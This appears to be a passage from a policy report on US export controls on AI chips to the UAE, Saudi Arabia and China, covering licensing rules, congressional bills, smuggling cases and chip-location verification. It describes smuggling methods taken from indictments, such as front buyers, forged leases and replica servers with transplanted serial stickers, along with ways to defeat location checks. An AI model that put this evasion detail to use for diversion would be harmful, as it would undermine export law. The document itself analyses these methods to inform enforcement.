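
G42 had used equipment from Huawei, worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI on Covid-19 testing and invested in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. The company disputed his allegations.

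G42 was already moving away from China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. A few months later, G42 said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoun, reportedly took over the fund that had held them. If so, the sale removed the investments from G42's books without ending the sheikh's connection to them. Removing Huawei equipment matters more for the security of American chips, and inspectors can check whether it has been done.

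Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The deal included a binding agreement on security and the use of American technology, worked out with the US and UAE governments. According to Reuters, Microsoft could impose financial penalties for violations and enforce them through arbitration in London. This made a private company partly responsible for policing a foreign partner in which it owned shares. Microsoft had good reason to be strict, since it could lose its own export licences over a scandal, but a fine would not recover stolen technology.

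Microsoft also built up its own data centres in the UAE. In November 2025 it reported that licences from the Biden administration had let it bring in the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020. The Trump administration had since approved the equivalent of another 60,400. Together these come to about 26,000 H100-equivalents.

### From the Abu Dhabi announcement to the first buildings

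President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, two days after his administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus, the largest such project outside the United States. Its first phase would be a 1-gigawatt data centre, and G42 would lead construction with American partners.

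The first phase is now called Stargate UAE, and its partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, puts its cost at $30 billion. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. The first licences did not come until the autumn, and they reportedly covered only American companies operating in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s, or their equivalent, for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-owned company. It attached security and reporting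 conditions that it described only in general terms.

A GB300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit processing power of an H100, so each approval covered the equivalent of up to 88,000 H100s. (Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two processors, so the figure doubles if the department was counting modules.) The 88,000 figure is well above the 50,000 that Biden's Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole UAE by default through 2027, but far below the 320,000 that G42 could have reached as a verified end user. The rule could have allowed G42 that larger quantity if it met published standards, whereas the Trump administration negotiated each step privately.

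35,000 GB300s would draw about 70 megawatts, at roughly 2 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server. That is around a third of the 200 megawatts that Stargate UAE planned to switch on first. To use the rest, the project needed either further approvals for G42 or chips owned by its American partners.

Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that G42's data-centre subsidiary, Khazna, announced in December 2026 that it had finished the two buildings for those 200 megawatts. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reported that commissioning had begun and that Khazna was preparing to hand over a separate 100-megawatt site in Ajman. During commissioning, engineers test the power, cooling and computers before customers use them, so the campus had probably not yet begun normal service. The two buildings make up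 a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 percent of the 5-gigawatt plan. The UAE is likely to spread the later phases over several sites because of Iran's attacks on the Gulf.

### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, the United States let the UAE government and a list of approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, called the change a boost to relations with an ally increasingly important to American strategy towards Iran.

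BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's long cooperation against Iran and its allied militias, including the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that year. It also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's own export controls. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to stop smugglers from using the country's ports and airports. In the rule, BIS therefore treats the UAE's position as a trading hub as both a reason for closer ties and a danger.

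BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the group with the most favourable treatment. Countries in A:5 are eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which lets them receive many military and dual-use goods without individual licences. In the UAE, however, only approved recipients can use STA.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | STA | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
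| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | No | Approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor | No | No | BIS intends to view licence applications favourably |
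| Other companies | No | No | May ask BIS for approval |

Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* contrasts these conditions with press coverage that described the goods as licence-free for the UAE as a whole. An exporter has to check that the company receiving the chips and every end user are approved. Neither Anthropic nor any American neocloud, for example, is on the list.

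Under the regulation published in the Federal Register, the approval of G42 and Core42 ends on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS explains in the introduction to the rule that the companies will have to apply to keep their approval if they have not become US companies by then, but the regulation itself has no such condition. This is less strict than the requirement described in press reports, that G42 become an American company within nine months. If G42 remained an Emirati company, it would lose its automatic status, but BIS could still approve it.

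BIS also does not define what it means to become a US company. If a new legal headquarters is enough, Sheikh Tahnoun could still control G42, although American courts and regulators would have more power over the parent company. If G42 needs American owners, the change would be much larger. A G42 with an American headquarters might also benefit from the exemption for American companies in Malaysia and the other four countries that BIS added in November, even though G42's Chinese ties worried Congress less than three years ago.

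Even after approval, separate rules on dangerous uses and barred users still apply, including BIS's November 2026 limits on Chinese companies' remote access. But the text contains no cybersecurity standards for the data centres and no ceiling on the number of chips. The agreement between the two governments or private assurances may include such terms.

The July rule also changed who makes the decisions. When a company asks to join the list, the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives no role to the departments of Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licences. Once a company is on the list, BIS can no longer routinely refuse its next shipment. It would have to remove the company from the list, which would be more public and probably slower. The April deadline lets the United States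 keep some of that leverage over G42 and Core42.

### MGX and the Trump family's stablecoin

BIS's promise to MGX has drawn the sharpest political objection. Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, also chairs MGX. In 2025 MGX invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and paid in USD1, a stablecoin issued by World Liberty Financial, which the Trump family partly owns. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer backs the tokens with dollars or government debt and normally keeps the interest. At a yield of 4 percent, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year while the tokens stayed in circulation.

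Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, argues that the administration is giving a company that has enriched the president's family favourable access to sensitive technology. Her case grew stronger in early 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoun had agreed, days before Trump's inauguration, to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. Warren called this corruption and urged the administration to reverse its chip sales to the UAE.

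The White House denies any conflict of interest and points out that Trump's children manage his businesses. The New York Times examined the stablecoin and chip deals in September 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in exchange for the other. The UAE could also offer money, electricity and military cooperation, so the chip deal might well have happened without the stablecoin deal. Still, the same sheikh was on the other side of both deals, and the published reasons for the rule do not explain why MGX, an investment company, deserves special treatment.

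Core42 defends its access to chips on security grounds. G42 runs its American hardware in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls on customers, staff and data that it presents as meeting American requirements. If the controls work, they address fears of diversion and theft, but not Warren's complaint about why the administration granted the access.

Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* confirms that MGX is not an approved recipient. Each export to it still needs a licence, and the departments of Defense and Energy can still object. The rule only shows officials and exporters how BIS intends to decide licence applications.

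### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia began later and has less favourable terms. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, in May 2025, the day before Trump's visit to Riyadh. Humain plans 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and about 6 gigawatts by 2034, more than the whole Abu Dhabi campus.

Humain's first order from Nvidia was for 18,000 GB300s. In November 2025, when the crown prince visited Washington, Humain announced a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI and plans with Amazon to install up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh. Humain does not have G42's history with China, and its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said it will not buy Huawei equipment.

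The 35,000 GB300s the United States approved that month would use less than 4 percent of the capacity Humain plans for 2030. The approval also sets only the maximum number of chips that can be shipped. Humain had planned to open its first data centres, in Riyadh and Dammam, in early 2026. American law keeps licence records confidential, so mainly the companies and the two governments know how many chips have been delivered.

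The July rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, which remains in D:4. Humain will therefore need new licences as it grows, and American companies generally need them for their own data centres in the kingdom. Washington thus has more control over the growth of compute in Saudi Arabia than it now has in the UAE. The Saudi government will presumably ask for the same terms as the UAE.

### The chip bills in Congress

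BIS made all these changes without a vote in Congress, and members of both parties now want more control. Their main proposal is the AI Overwatch Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in January that it had approved a House version (*Chairman Mast HFAC Advances AI Overwatch Act*, 2026). Three Republican and three Democratic senators, including Warren, introduced a Senate version in April.

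The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced, would ban licences for the strongest chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and to companies with headquarters there. For older designs, the ban would start at a TPP of 21,000, which covers Nvidia's main Blackwell data-centre chips but not the H200, at about 15,800. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, it would start at 4,800, so a new Nvidia chip just under 21,000 would still be banned. Before licensing a weaker chip for one of these countries, BIS would have to send the application to Congress at least 30 days in advance and certify that the sale would not harm national security.

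The version that congressional leaders negotiated for the annual defence bill seems narrower in one respect and broader in another. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, the ban on Blackwell-class chips would last at least 18 months, and the act would address remote access by Chinese companies. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

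WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that the AI Overwatch Act was in the Senate's defence bill. Two more bills are moving through Congress alongside it. The Chip Security Act deals with tracking exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment in China. China's government denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval the measures needed, approved them on December 3.

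The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on December 8. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that the text included all three measures and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a much better chance of becoming law than they would as separate bills. Negotiators can still remove a measure before the final vote. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to keep a similar proposal, the GAIN AI Act, out of that year's bill.

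The April version of the AI Overwatch Act would also make it easier for American companies to build in partner countries. A "trusted United States person" could send chips to most of the world, including Saudi Arabia, without a licence if it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, a company would need strong physical and cyber security, checks on its customers and annual audits or attestations. It would also have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. G42 would probably fail to meet the last requirement even if it became an American company, because so much of its hardware is in Abu Dhabi.

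The bill would also have BIS consider extending the exemption to allied countries, which it defines as those in Group A on January 1, 2026. The UAE joined the group six months after that date, so it would not qualify as an allied country.

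## How chips are diverted to buyers who may not have them

Export licensing depends on the buyer named in the paperwork, so a Chinese company that wants Nvidia's best chips can try to have another company named instead. Until November 2026, when BIS extended its licence requirement to Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries, companies there were useful intermediaries because most could buy advanced chips without a licence as long as they had no Chinese parent.

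### From the factory to Shenzhen

Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants 100 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The big server makers will not knowingly sell to it, so it goes to a broker. The broker finds a company in Southeast Asia that will order the servers as if for its own data centre. The server maker's compliance staff ask who will use the servers and where, and the Southeast Asian company sends them a signed statement and a lease for data-centre space. If these look convincing, the server maker ships the order.

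The intermediary then hires a freight company, which puts the servers in plain boxes and sends them on to China. This second shipment needs an American licence that the intermediary doesn't have.

Smugglers face less risk once the servers are in China. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), selling them there is legal, and buyers may pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI's figures for the largest known case imply a manufacturer's price of about $250,000 per server, so smugglers would take in an extra $12.5 million to $25 million on 100 servers.

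The server maker or BIS may ask to inspect the machines months later, when they are already in China. The intermediary can delay the visit or claim that the servers are still in their boxes. In the case against three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, prosecutors say the accused prepared replicas to show inspectors.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send Super Micro servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, from its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The allegations appear in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

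Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through its Taiwan site to Company-1. A freight company then repacked them in unmarked boxes to be sent to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers this way in 2024 and 2025.

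Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At $250,000 each, that is about 2,000 servers, or nearly 100 a day. For the rest of the $2.5 billion, prosecutors give no total for what reached China, but they allege in the indictment that most of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants went there.

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, so that Company-1 would seem to have enough space for the servers it was buying.

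For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas of Super Micro servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker prepared some of the replicas again. According to prosecutors, they used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, then moved them onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded this.

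Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reported that it is a Bangkok company central to Thailand's national AI effort, and that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several final customers. Both claims come from unnamed people familiar with the matter. If the first claim is right, the company's role in the national AI effort gave it a plausible reason to order many servers.

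Super Micro is not a defendant. The company told Gerut that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the investigation (*Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, 2026). Its chief executive later argued that the company itself had been deceived.

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, as a defendant. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that, according to the department, one of his companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

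The new indictment quotes text messages that, if genuine, are hard to explain innocently. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which draws on the indictment and Associated Press reporting, reports that the server maker put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and wrote that the real buyer was Megaspeed. By this account, the compliance check worked, but Liaw, a board member, arranged a way around it.

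These remain allegations against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang and Shao are fugitives. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls. That plea makes the main allegations much more credible than they were in March, but no jury has yet heard the evidence about anyone else.

Other recent cases involve smaller amounts. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, who is accused of smuggling servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that three people tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand.

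### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed began as part of 7Road, a Chinese video-game company, and separated from it in 2023. Within two years it was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. It owned servers in data centres in the region and rented them to customers including Chinese companies, which was generally lawful.

Some of Megaspeed's chips were suspected of having gone to China because the company had imported more than people could find. Bloomberg examined customs records and found that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Visitors to the sites found only a few thousand Blackwell chips, and Epoch AI assumes that about 80 percent of the missing chips were Blackwells.

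A gap like this does not prove smuggling, because new servers can spend months in a warehouse waiting for power or cooling, and a customs record may describe a shipment differently from an engineer's on-site list. Still, 50,000 chips would fill more than 6,000 servers, which is a lot to have in storage, and a company that had them could settle the question by showing them.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in early December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. The sales stopped in June 2025, according to Inquisitr. Huang also told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to find out what had happened.

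Singapore's police have investigated whether Megaspeed broke local law, and US officials have examined whether it helped Chinese companies evade export controls. The December indictment seems to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged the company itself. Megaspeed has described its business as "legitimate and lawful" and says it is conducting an internal inquiry.

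Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 after revelations about an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), who led Megaspeed until 2025. Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated him on November 23, less than two weeks later, as Stanciuc reported in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (2026).

The count of 50,000 missing chips may leave out the servers described in the indictment. In April 2026, Epoch AI understood that Megaspeed bought its hardware from Nvidia and the server maker Aivres. The 1,000 or more servers that Shao allegedly ordered for Megaspeed and its customers came from Super Micro, through a company in Japan. If they went straight to China, they may never have appeared among Megaspeed's imports, and their chips would be in addition to the 50,000.

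### How many chips have reached China

Epoch AI's estimate, published in April 2026, counts hardware physically moved into China through the end of 2025 and leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It starts with a list of allegations from indictments and news investigations, excluding attempts known to have failed. These allegations add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

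Two cases, Super Micro with 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed with 111,000, make up almost 90 percent of the list's total. The other ten or so cases range from a student with six chips to a Singapore cloud company linked to 10,000, and include a broker said to have handled 4,800.

To get from allegations to a total, Epoch AI had to estimate how many allegations are true and how much smuggling nobody has noticed. In simplified form:

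total smuggled ≈ (alleged chips × share that really reached China) ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers reached China. The midpoint is about 106,000 H100-equivalents. Its range for Megaspeed starts at zero, so a rough calculation might count half of the missing chips, or 55,000. The remaining cases add about 30,000, which makes 191,000. Epoch AI also applies a general discount of about 20 percent for inaccurate reports, which leaves 153,000. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation, which draws thousands of random values for each uncertain number, gives a median of 530,000 by this method.

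The detection rate matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Nobody can observe undetected smuggling, so Epoch AI used detection rates for other hidden crimes as a guide. These are estimated at about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because one arrest of a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, while a note gives 10 to 60. In the rough calculation above, a detection rate of 10 percent would raise the total to 1.5 million, and 80 percent would lower it to 190,000.

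Epoch AI also estimated the total from the Chinese side of the trade. Journalists had found dozens of dealers selling restricted chips. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It raised the upper limit for April to July 2025, when the United States also blocked the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips were sold in those months. Epoch AI then added an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling. This method gives a median of 700,000.

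Epoch AI's main estimate, which combines the two methods, has a median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute and 3 percent of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's AI compute.

Epoch AI compares its results with two other estimates. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated chip smuggling in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, of the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their figures to 2025.

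| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Total, with 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer calculation from it. The estimates differ mainly over which chips are smuggled. Epoch AI thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were the newer Blackwells, each of which counts as more than two H100s.

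Epoch AI's result could be too high. Megaspeed's missing chips may be in a warehouse in Malaysia, dealers who talk to reporters may exaggerate their sales, and several dealers may advertise the same stock. The result could also be too low, because a state-backed buyer with its own shipping arrangements might avoid both dealers and American investigators, and would then barely show up in either estimate. The range may also be too narrow. Averaging two estimates reduces the uncertainty properly only if their errors are independent, and both of these rely partly on the same news reports.

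Events since April have made the low end of the range less likely. Sun's guilty plea supports the largest item on the list, and the October arrest near Los Angeles involved another $300 million of servers, containing perhaps 10,000 chips. A total of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents now seems well supported. Any estimate of whether it is closer to 400,000 or a million depends mostly on a guess about the detection rate.

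In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Malaysian and Chinese customs data. Malaysia recorded $3.8 billion of exports to China in the trade categories that cover AI servers, while China recorded $0.6 billion of imports from Malaysia in those categories. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted entirely of AI servers at $250,000 each, it would represent about 100,000 chips.

Part of the gap could have causes other than smuggling. Customs services usually record imports by country of origin, so China may list a server assembled in Taiwan and sold on from Malaysia as Taiwanese. The categories also include ordinary computers. The comparison would miss smuggled shipments declared to Malaysian customs as going to Hong Kong or Vietnam. The mismatch helps investigators decide where to look, but it is a poor way to count diverted chips.

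### Inspections

BIS visits exported servers to check on them, which it calls post-shipment verification. In 2025, only one of its roughly dozen export control officers abroad covered all of Southeast Asia. Congress has since raised the agency's budget by roughly a quarter. More officers would help, but the Super Micro case suggests that how they carry out the checks also matters.

A replica server with a genuine serial-number sticker can pass an inspection that only counts servers, but it fails when someone turns it on. An inspector would not have to test many servers to find a fake. If a fraction *f* of the servers are fake and the inspector tests *n* chosen at random, the chance of missing every fake is (1 − *f*)^*n*. When half are fake, testing ten leaves a chance of about 0.1 percent. When a tenth are fake, testing 30 leaves a chance of about 4 percent.

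This works only if the inspector makes the choice and the servers have power. Boxed servers in a warehouse have no power, so a buyer that doesn't have its servers can avoid the check by claiming they are still in storage. A seller could refuse to ship the next order until the buyer had installed the last one. Honest buyers would dislike this because they often order chips well before a building is ready.

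Even a thorough inspection shows only where the servers were that day. A broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, and the order was so large that Nvidia required a visit to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still lists the 2,400 chips as allegedly diverted. BIS also needs the host government's cooperation to work on its territory, and a government that wants to attract data centres may not welcome frequent visits.

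### Checks by the seller

Sellers see far more transactions than BIS does. They know who ordered, who paid and how quickly the orders grew, and they can compare a customer's purchases with its ability to use them. The roughly 80,000 chips in Epoch AI's figure for the Super Micro case would fill about 10,000 servers, which would need 120 megawatts before cooling, at around 12 kilowatts each. A customer could forge a lease for a data centre of that size, but the seller could check with the local power company whether the site has a grid connection to match.

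A seller loses money when it refuses a sale. Liaw's job was to develop new business, and if prosecutors are right, he treated his company's compliance staff as an obstacle. Compliance staff can do little to stop a senior executive who can overrule them. Nvidia has responded to its own troubles by giving independent directors oversight of export controls and looking for a compliance chief who will report to a board committee, according to GeekRadar's *Nvidia brings Jensen Huang back as CEO while its board investigation continues* (2026). This is better than having compliance report to sales, though directors also answer to shareholders, who want revenue.

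Another problem is that many of Nvidia's chips pass through server makers and distributors before they reach the buyer. Oreskovic reports that Huang told the Senate committee diversion was hard to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". This fairly describes a long supply chain, but it is a weaker defence in the case of Megaspeed, which was large enough for Nvidia to visit and catalogue.

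### Location verification

US officials have hidden tracking devices in some server shipments, according to an August 2025 Reuters report, but a smuggler who repacks the servers may find them. Location verification would instead use the chip's own electronics and network connection, which could provide evidence of where the chip is.

Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known location, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the result back at once. The signature proves which chip answered, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The landmark measures how long the exchange took.

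Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and equipment along the way adds delay.

This test makes it hard for a smuggler to pass off a distant chip as a nearby one. The smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make light travel faster. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a landmark in Singapore. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, could reply in under 10 milliseconds on a decent connection.

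The location of the landmark also matters. A circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres around Bangkok reaches into the south of China's Yunnan province. To rule out Yunnan, a verifier would need either a faster reply from Bangkok or a second landmark farther south, such as one in Singapore, so that it could check that the chip lay inside both circles. Two or three landmarks per region would probably be enough to identify the country a chip is in in most cases, but not the exact building.

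The best way for a smuggler to defeat location checks is to copy the cryptographic key out of a chip, so that a cheap computer in Malaysia could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Designers can make this difficult by storing the key in protected hardware and giving every chip a different one, so that a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to break into each of them. Older chips have weaker protection and may not support location checks well.

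A simpler attack is to disconnect the chip. Many companies keep their AI servers off the public internet for good reasons, so a missing response does not prove diversion. But the seller or BIS can use missing responses to list which buyers to ask about, and a buyer with 5,000 chips that don't respond would need to explain why. With so few inspectors, that list might be the main benefit.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification on exported advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. It doesn't specify a technique, so companies could use software or firmware instead of redesigning the chip. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, or that someone had tampered with it. The defence bill now before Congress includes a version of the act.

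The requirement would not help find most chips that have already been smuggled, because their new owners have no reason to install an update that reports their location. It would also not stop Chinese companies from remotely using chips in declared data centres. As location checks make smuggling harder, more buyers will presumably rent chips instead.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia has argued against building tracking or shutdown functions into its chips. In an August 2025 article, its chief security officer, David Reber, warned that hidden controls would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. He cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that let the government read users' messages. The government abandoned the chip after researchers found a serious flaw in it.

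Supporters of location verification reply that it needs much less access than that. A chip that signs a random number reveals its identity and rough distance, but nothing about the data it is processing. The owner can know exactly how the function works. Verification also does not require the ability to disable a chip remotely, an ability that raises harder questions about power over other countries' data centres. Reber's argument is strong against a secret kill switch but much weaker against an open distance check. Some of it still applies, because any code that answers messages from outside can contain bugs, and a six-month deadline might lead companies to write that code in a hurry.

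Nvidia has since shown that the method is practical. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built software that could show which country a chip was in, partly from the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it. The software can help a cloud company keep track of its own hardware, but a smuggler would decline to install it, so it does little to prevent diversion unless a law or sales contract makes it compulsory.

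Another objection is that foreign customers may not want American chips that report their location. Chinese officials have used the issue against Nvidia. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Some buyers might choose Huawei instead, but those in the Gulf and Southeast Asia have few comparable alternatives, and many already accept reporting conditions and inspections to get Nvidia's chips. Automatic location checks could replace some of those inspections for honest buyers.

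After the Super Micro charges, Nvidia told Gerut that diversion was "a losing proposition across the board", because it provides no service or support for diverted systems. Buyers seem to disagree, since they have paid well above the normal price for years. In 2025, Reuters found about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen that repaired Nvidia's AI chips, one of them as many as 500 a month. Lack of official support makes a smuggled cluster more expensive to run and probably less reliable, but the alternative for a company that cannot legally buy the chips is often a slower Chinese chip or a rented one abroad.

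## How Chinese companies rent chips in third countries

A Chinese AI developer that rents chips abroad does not need repacked boxes or replica servers to hide smuggling. For example, a data-centre company in Malaysia buys the chips, installs them at the location listed in the export paperwork and sells the developer time on them. Inspectors who visit find every server in place and working. Only the training data and the finished model cross the border, and customs officers have no reason to stop either.

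The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with hard drives full of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, where the engineers planned to train AI models to take back to China. They presumably used hard drives because large collections of images and video are slow to send over the internet. A trained model is easier to move, because one with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive.

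Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken the law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The ministry said Malaysian law did not treat servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods, and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions". It also said evading export controls was illegal, and offered to help other governments monitor sensitive goods. China's foreign ministry said Chinese companies had to obey local law, and objected to anyone coercing other countries into limiting cooperation with China.

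### Why American rules mostly allowed it

In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that American controls therefore did not stop a data centre from serving customers in countries it could not have shipped the chips to.

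The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore needed a licence to buy advanced chips, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026) notes that BIS's May 2026 guidance on such subsidiaries did not, "until further notice", require genuine data-centre operators to stop using or servicing the chips they had.

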